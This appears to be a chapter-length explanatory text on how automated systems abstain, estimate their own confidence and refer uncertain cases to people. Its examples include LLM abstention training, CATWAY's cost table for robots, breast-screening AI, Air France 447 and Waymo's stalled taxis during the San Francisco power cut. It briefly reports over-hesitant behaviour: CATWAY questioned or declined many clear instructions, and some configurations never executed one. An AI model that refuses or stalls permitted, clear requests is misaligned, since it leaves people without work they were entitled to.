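| Qwen3-30B Thinking | 21.1% | 77.8% | 63.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1, 14B version | 18.6% | 64.7% | 52.7% |

Training roughly tripled how often the models abstained, but both still answered some problems after writing that information was missing. Gu and colleagues therefore trained models to decide first whether a question was answerable and to stop at once if it was not. The models then abstained in nearly every case where they had identified a gap, but they could still answer when they failed to identify one.

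On an answerable question, the scoring in this training deducts no points for a wrong answer but deducts one for abstaining. A model that has all the information but is unsure of the answer therefore scores better by guessing, so the training teaches it to abstain only when information is missing.

A confidence threshold has roughly the opposite weakness. *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (2026) found that one threshold cannot catch both wrong answers and unanswerable questions. If a user asks why the pump's third sensor failed when the pump has only two, a model may give the same plausible explanation every time and so appear confident. Detecting such questions required a separate signal. This was true for five open models with 2 to 14 billion parameters, and for real users' questions that contained false premises. Much larger models may behave differently, but a developer would have to test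 them for both kinds of error to find out.

### A robot's estimate of its own chances

For a robot, the useful question is often whether it can complete a task, which depends on more than one answer being right. Israelsen, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *A Good Bot Always Knows Its Limitations*, divide this into five estimates, which together they call factorized machine self-confidence:

- **Outcome assessment:** whether the likely results meet the user's standard.
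- **Solver quality:** how well the planning software can solve this decision problem.
- **Model quality:** how well the robot's model and data fit the real task.
- **Alignment:** whether the robot's objectives match what the user wants.
- **Past experience:** how the robot has done on related tasks.

The method is designed for robots that plan with a Markov decision process, the type of model behind ACAS X. To assess outcomes, the software simulates the task many times and compares the spread of results with a standard set by the user. Suppose 930 of 1,000 simulated deliveries arrive within 30 minutes but only 400 within 20. The robot should then report high confidence if the customer can wait 30 minutes and low confidence if the customer needs the delivery within 20. The actual measure also depends on how far results exceed or miss the standard. To assess solver quality, the software uses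 a surrogate model, a quick approximation that predicts performance so that the robot doesn't have to work through every task in full.

Israelsen and colleagues tested these two estimates in simulations of a delivery robot facing an adversary, and both behaved as intended across different task settings. They describe the other three estimates but do not compute them, and they leave tests with human users to separate studies.

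The missing model-quality estimate matters most because the outcome assessment relies on the robot's own model. If that model leaves out a locked gate, the simulated robot will drive through it 1,000 times and the assessment will show high confidence. Schiaparelli's engineers had the same problem when they ran many simulations with one incomplete model of the parachute.

### What a rule-based system can report about itself

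"No rule matched" is a crude warning, since it misses every case where the wrong rule matches. MYCIN's developers went further with TEIRESIAS, a program that helped experts edit rules. According to *Knowledge Engineering*, it built models of the existing rules and used them to point out areas where the rule base was incomplete. Such a program might find that nearly every rule for stopping the pump checks how long it has been running, and flag a new rule that doesn't. This helps the person writing the rule, but it does not indicate how reliable a particular decision is. It also depends on the existing rules being a good guide to what is missing.

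A rule-based program can record how often each rule turned out to be right, so that a rule that was right in 388 of 400 cases would have a confidence of 97%. Ripple-down rules already store the case that led to each rule, and software could warn when a new case differs greatly from the stored one. Conformal prediction would also work with MYCIN's certainty factors, because it needs only scores and held-out cases, not probabilities.

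A supporter of estimators can answer that these statistics come from outside the rules. The rule "if the temperature is high, stop the pump" doesn't indicate how often it will be wrong, and MYCIN's certainty factors stayed as the experts had set them unless someone edited the rule. A track record is also weak evidence about rare cases. The filter on the Airbus A330 had an excellent record, but it failed when two spikes in sensor data arrived 1.2 seconds apart.

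A rule such as "Add $50 for each child" needs no stated confidence, because it sets a policy and a claimant's entitlement under it is not a guess. But Robodebt's averaging and the similar calculation in MiDAS inferred what people had earned in particular weeks, and treated the inference as fact. Rules that make such inferences need a measured error rate as much as any estimator does. Checking a hundred of MiDAS's fraud findings by hand in the first month would probably have revealed how many were wrong.

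## Handing uncertain cases to people

Michigan designed MiDAS to run without human intervention, so nobody reviewed the doubtful fraud findings before the letters went out. A program with well-calibrated confidence can decide the cases it will probably get right and refer the rest to a person. The confidence required to decide a case automatically depends on how much harm an error would do and how much work a referral would take.

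### When it pays to ask

Suppose a wrong decision costs 20 and asking a person costs 2. If the program is right with probability p, acting alone costs (1 − p) × 20 on average, so it should act alone when

(1 − p) × 20 < 2, or p > 90%

Suppose an error costs 20 and asking a person costs between 1 and 3. At 95% confidence, acting costs 1 on average, so the program should go ahead. At 85%, acting costs 3 on average, so the program should ask. In general, it should act when its confidence is above 1 − (cost of asking / cost of an error).

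C. K. Chow published a rule of this kind in 1957 for machines that read printed characters, and worked out its consequences in a second paper in 1970. Chow's machine had a "reject option", which left a character unnamed if the probability of the best guess fell below a threshold. Raising the threshold reduces errors but increases the number of rejected characters.

This calculation assumes that the person is always right. If the person is wrong with probability q, asking costs 2 + 20q, and asking is worthwhile only if the person is right at least 10 percentage points more often than the program. A program that is 70% sure should decide alone if the person would be right only 75% of the time.

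A method called learning to defer builds this comparison into training. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel introduced the name in *Predict Responsibly* (2018). The training data include both the correct answer to each case and the answer a person gave, so the program can learn which cases people handle better and concentrate on the others. But the method needs records of people's decisions, which go out of date when the staff or their working conditions change.

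The idea predates its name. *Decision Methods for Adaptive Task-Sharing in Associate Systems* (Paterson and Fehling, 2013), which presents work from the early 1990s, describes a program designed to manage a fleet of rovers on Mars. In the paper's example, a rover reaches a field of rocks and the program has to choose how far to go around it. The program can interpret the rover's picture itself or send it to Earth, but a message takes 10 to 45 minutes round trip, depending on where the planets are.

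Suppose a bad route wastes three hours. If the program would choose badly 30% of the time and the experts on Earth 5% of the time, asking them avoids 45 wasted minutes on average. That justifies a 10-minute delay if the experts are quick, but not a 45-minute delay, because the experts also need time to study the picture. Paterson and Fehling found that, with the numbers they tried, the program sometimes consulted Earth and sometimes acted alone. They warned that estimating how well people would judge such pictures was a substantial job in itself.

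### What triggers a referral

A rule-based system refers a case to a person if no rule matches, or if a written rule tells it to. The pump's "call a technician" is an example of the first, and the campus security system's requirement that an administrator approve medium-risk cases is an example of the second. An estimator refers a case if its highest probability is below the threshold. Both kinds of system can refer many cases in unfamiliar surroundings, as the liver programs did when they left more than half of another hospital's patients unclassified.

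Neither trigger catches the system's own confident errors, such as MYCIN's advice on cholera or the pump program's near-certain diagnosis of a worn bearing.

A designer can use both triggers together, which helps if the rules and the estimator make different mistakes. The designer can also send people a random sample of the cases that the program decided with high confidence. If 2% of those decisions are wrong, a sample of 100 has about an 87% chance of containing at least one error. Checking the sample won't help people affected by errors outside it, but it can reveal that the program is making errors.

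### A robot that can act, ask or refuse

Derner (2026), in *CATWAY*, extended the cost rule to robots that receive instructions through a language model. An instruction may be clear, ambiguous, infeasible (the robot lacks an object or ability it needs) or unsafe. The robot's operator sets a cost for each possible response:

| | Clear | Ambiguous | Infeasible | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Execute | 0 | 5 | 3 | 20 |
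| Ask | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Refuse | 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 |

Suppose the program thinks an instruction is 90% likely to be clear, 6% ambiguous and 4% unsafe. The expected costs are:

- Execute: 0.06 × 5 + 0.04 × 20 = 1.10
- Ask: 0.90 × 1 + 0.04 × 2 = 0.98
- Refuse: 0.90 × 4 + 0.06 × 3 = 3.78

The robot therefore asks. If the 4% moved from unsafe to clear, executing would cost only 0.30 and the robot would go ahead.

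When the only doubt is whether an instruction is clear or unsafe, the robot executes it if the probability that it is clear is above 18/19, or about 95%. This threshold is higher than the 90% in the simple example because asking about a clear instruction carries a penalty of only 1. Below 40%, the robot refuses without asking.

To get the probabilities, CATWAY has the language model classify the instruction ten times and then rate how ambiguous, infeasible and risky it is. A formula fitted to 432 household instructions combines the answers. Derner then tested the formula, unchanged, on other household instructions, on instructions for two new robots (an assembly arm and a delivery robot), and on TRUST-NAV, a set of smart-home navigation instructions by other researchers. The test used three small language models, each with and without a reasoning step. The table gives the average cost per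 instruction.

| Method | Household | New robots | TRUST-NAV |
|---|---|---|---|
| CATWAY | 0.277 | 0.052 | 0.120 |
| Conformal prediction on the ten answers | 0.399 | 0.053 | 0.105 |
| Model told the costs and asked to choose | 0.573 | 0.173 | 0.187 |
| Model simply asked to choose | 0.827 | 0.308 | 0.402 |

CATWAY was clearly better than asking the model directly, although it needed eleven model responses per decision instead of one. Outside the household instructions, conformal prediction did about as well as CATWAY.

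CATWAY carried out none of the 142 unsafe instructions with any of the models. Models given a simple prompt to choose carried out only one unsafe instruction in 852 decisions, so most of CATWAY's advantage must have come from the other kinds of instruction. CATWAY was also more hesitant, executing 72% of the clear household instructions, compared with 92% for the simple prompt.

The ten answers were a poor measure of confidence by themselves, because they were unanimous for at least 74% of instructions. The program then has to decide how much probability to leave for conditions that no answer named. If it leaves 4% for each of the other three, the expected penalty is about 1.1 for executing and 1.0 for asking, so the robot questions every clear instruction. If it leaves 1% for each, the expected penalty for executing falls to about 0.3 and the robot never asks. With two of the six model settings,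 a version that used only the ten answers never executed a clear instruction.

The tests used written instructions and decisions, with no physical robot. Derner also settled on which designs to compare after seeing some test results, which may make the best-scoring design look better than it is.

### Referral in breast screening

Medicine has some of the best measurements of what referral achieves. Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues (2023) developed CoDoC, a program that learns from past cases when to rely on a diagnostic AI and when to rely on the clinician. In a test on old records of British mammograms, it would have reduced false alarms by 25% without missing more cancers, and clinicians would have had 66% fewer images to read. The test did not affect any patient's care.

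*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar arrangement in practice, in a study of 463,094 women in Germany. The AI marked mammograms as normal when it was confident and left uncertain ones unmarked for radiologists to judge. If a radiologist judged a mammogram normal but the AI rated it highly suspicious, the radiologist received a warning to look again.

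With the AI, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.7 without it, and called back slightly fewer women for further tests. The AI's warnings led to 204 cancer diagnoses. Radiologists also found 20 cancers in women whose mammograms the AI had marked as normal. A confidence threshold alone would have missed these cancers, because the AI was confident that the mammograms were normal.

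Radiologists chose when to use the AI, so the two groups of women may have differed in ways that the statistical adjustments did not capture. The results support using a program's confidence to direct people's attention. But because radiologists still read every mammogram, the results don't establish how many cancers a program would miss if nobody read the images it marked as normal.

### Taking over in seconds

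A radiologist can set a difficult image aside for an hour, but a pilot or driver may have to take control of a moving aircraft or car at once, often without knowing why the automation disengaged.

On 1 June 2009, Air France flight 447 was crossing the Atlantic at 35,000 feet when ice crystals blocked the probes that measure its airspeed. The aircraft was an Airbus A330, the same type as Qantas flight 72. Its computers correctly detected that the speed readings disagreed, so the autopilot disconnected and the controls switched to a mode without the usual protection against stalling.

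The readings recovered within about a minute. By then the pilot at the controls had pulled the nose up, and the aircraft had climbed steeply and lost speed. It stalled and fell into the sea less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected, killing all 228 people on board.

The final report of the French accident investigation agency, the BEA (2012), found that the crew had not been trained to fly manually at high altitude with unreliable airspeed. The stall warning may have confused them further. The software treated the angle of attack as invalid when the measured speed was very low, so the warning stopped while the aircraft was still stalled. When the pilot correctly lowered the nose, the reading became valid and the warning started again.

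Abstaining was reasonable here, since an autopilot acting on false speeds could also have caused an accident. But it left two surprised pilots with a problem they had never practised and a display that didn't show what had failed.

Under UN Regulation No. 157, an automated lane-keeping system that asks the driver to take over must normally wait at least 10 seconds for a response before it begins to stop the car by itself. At 130 km/h, the car travels about 360 metres in that time. The system may begin stopping the car immediately if there is a severe failure.

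Ten seconds is enough for most drivers to take back control from an automated car. Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019) combined 129 studies in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* and found an average take-over time of about 2.7 seconds. The averages for different test conditions ranged from under one second to almost 20. In a simulator experiment by Eriksson and Stanton (2017), drivers who were not in a hurry took from 1.9 to 25.7 seconds.

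These times measure how soon drivers take control, but driving well again takes longer. In another simulator experiment, Merat, Jamson and colleagues (2014) found that drivers needed about 35 to 40 seconds to steady their steering. A driver can therefore take control within the 10-second limit and still be steering unsteadily when the danger arrives.

A machine can also hand over control gradually. Owan, Garbini and Devasia (2015), in *Uncertainty-based Arbitration of Human-Machine Shared Control*, tested this with a robot arm that puts a peg into a hole. The robot's share of control is 1 minus its probability of failure. For example, if that probability is 30% and the robot's target is 10 mm while the person's is 20 mm, the arm goes to 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 20 = 13 mm. The control handle also exerts a force on the person, and this force weakens as the robot becomes less certain.

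With shared control, the arm could tolerate errors in the hole's position more than five times larger than it could alone. When the person's commands differed sharply from the robot's near the hole, control sometimes switched rapidly back and forth, so the researchers added a filter to smooth the changes.

Blending works for small corrections to one movement. It can be dangerous when there are two ways around an obstacle. If the driver steers left and the car steers right, the blended command could send the car straight into it. The formula that Owan and colleagues propose for several kinds of failure also seems to be wrong. It multiplies the failure probabilities together, so two independent failures with a 50% chance each would give the robot 75% of the control, although the chance that neither occurs is only 25%. The experiment avoided this problem because it used only one kind of failure.

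### When every case becomes uncertain at once

Suppose a system handles 1,000 cases an hour and normally refers 50 of them to staff who can deal with 100 an hour. If the cases are independent, chance alone would typically move the hourly number of referrals about seven away from 50, and would almost never raise it to 100.

A single disturbance, such as a storm or a software update, can make many cases uncertain at once. If staff can review 100 cases an hour and referrals rise to 400 an hour, the backlog grows by 300 cases an hour. After two hours, 600 cases are waiting, and a new one has to wait six hours. Even if referrals then drop back to 50 an hour, clearing the backlog takes another 12 hours.

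The original threshold was based on a fixed cost of asking, but the delay also raises that cost. If it rises from 2 to 8, the threshold falls from 90% to 60%, because many moderately risky decisions are better than a long wait. An operator of CATWAY could make this change by editing the cost table. Doubling the cost of a question would let the robot execute a possibly ambiguous instruction at 71% confidence, down from 83%. The lower threshold would still lead to more errors, and they would occur during an emergency.

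### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to almost a third of San Francisco and knocked out many traffic lights. Waymo's driverless taxis are designed to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a remote assistant to confirm that it is safe to go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the taxis crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day, but that a spike in these requests created a backlog and left some cars waiting in the road.

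A filing to the state regulator by Waymo (2026) gives the times:

- **About noon:** Some traffic lights were already out, but the cars had no notable trouble for several hours.
- **About 5 p.m.:** Requests rose well above their usual number, and the assistants took longer to answer. Some cars stayed at dark junctions while they waited.
- **About 5:55 p.m.:** Waymo suspended its service and began to park its cars or send them back to the depot.

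Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars spent time in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. Many cars must have stopped more than once, although SFCTA, the city's transportation authority, describes the stops as more than 1,500 stalled taxis. Some of the stops were in ordinary traffic jams, and in over 96% of all the stops, the car eventually drove on by itself.

Waymo's account fits the pattern of a shared disturbance well. The cars could handle dark traffic lights, and asking people for confirmation had worked in smaller power cuts. Waymo said it had introduced these requests out of caution when it had fewer cars on the road. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that the incident looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars.

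The size of the backlog is unknown because Waymo has not published how many requests arrived or how long each took. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reported about 70 remote assistants on duty worldwide in February 2026 for 3,000 cars, or about one for every 43 cars. That is enough only if few cars need help at the same time. None of the seven companies that answered a US senator's questions disclosed how often remote assistants intervene, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026).

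Such a backlog is worse with cars than with paperwork, because a waiting car blocks the road. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society pointed to pictures of robotaxis blocking other robotaxis. Assistants may then have to free the cars in a particular order, which is difficult if they handle each request separately.

The emergency services had trouble reaching Waymo as well. The Voice of San Francisco reported from a hearing in March 2026 that city staff had called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times, and that one caller had spent 53 minutes on hold. SFCTA says Waymo cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and obstructed firefighters at two fires. People had to retrieve at least 63 cars by hand.

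Waymo has since made two main changes. An alert now warns its staff when requests about dark traffic lights suddenly increase, and the company can mark a region as having a power cut. A Waymo manager told the hearing that cars in a marked region don't need to ask about dark lights (Wang (2026), in *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*). This is sensible because a power cut explains hundreds of dark lights that would each be puzzling alone, so one answer can replace hundreds.

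It works only for the disturbance Waymo has already seen. In Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026), Koopman argued that regulators should require proof that the cars could cope with an earthquake. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, called for backup remote staff in case of a catastrophic failure. Extra staff would help with any disturbance, but they would have little to do most of the time.

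California has also tightened its rules. Companies must answer calls from first responders within 30 seconds, and officials can electronically order cars to leave an emergency area, according to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*. Waymo cars were still involved in gridlock during the Fourth of July celebrations, after which San Francisco's mayor asked the state for standards covering major events and emergencies, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown fed holiday traffic* (2026).

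### The people who receive the cases

Too few referrals also cause trouble, because people are bad at watching for something that hardly ever happens. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), volunteers looked for tools in cluttered pictures. They missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when only one in a hundred did. Uber's operator in Tempe had a similar job, watching a car that usually drove without her help.

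People can also lose skills they seldom use. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied Polish doctors who had begun using an AI to find growths in the bowel. When the doctors worked without the AI, they found at least one precancerous growth in 22.4% of examinations, down from 28.4% before it was introduced. The study compared two periods, so other changes at the clinics may explain part of the drop.

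Even an attentive person may defer to the machine's suggestion. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate mammograms for *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), and showed them suggested ratings that supposedly came from an AI, some of which were deliberately wrong. The least experienced rated about 80% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right and about 20% when it was wrong. The most experienced rated 82% and 46% correctly.

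Such deference can remove the benefit of human review. Suppose a program refers 100 cases and its suggestion is wrong in 20 of them. With the costs used earlier, 20 for each error and 2 for each review, accepting every suggestion would cost 400. Reviewing all 100 cases costs 200. If the reviewers correct half the errors, the remaining ten cost another 200, which brings the total to the same 400. If they correct only a fifth, as the least experienced radiologists might, the total is 520, more than the cost of accepting every suggestion without review.

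Remote assistance for cars raises the opposite question of whether the machine should follow the person. Waymo says that its cars can reject an assistant's advice, and all seven companies told Senator Markey that their cars would ignore dangerous advice. His office replied that a federal investigation of an incident involving a Waymo car casts doubt on this.

One way to reduce deference is to have reviewers record their own judgement before they see the machine's. This takes longer, so each review costs more and the same staff can handle fewer cases. Managers can also mix in test cases with known answers, as airport security does when it adds images of fake weapons to X-rays of luggage. The test cases make targets less rare and measure how often each reviewer is wrong, which is the figure used in learning to defer.
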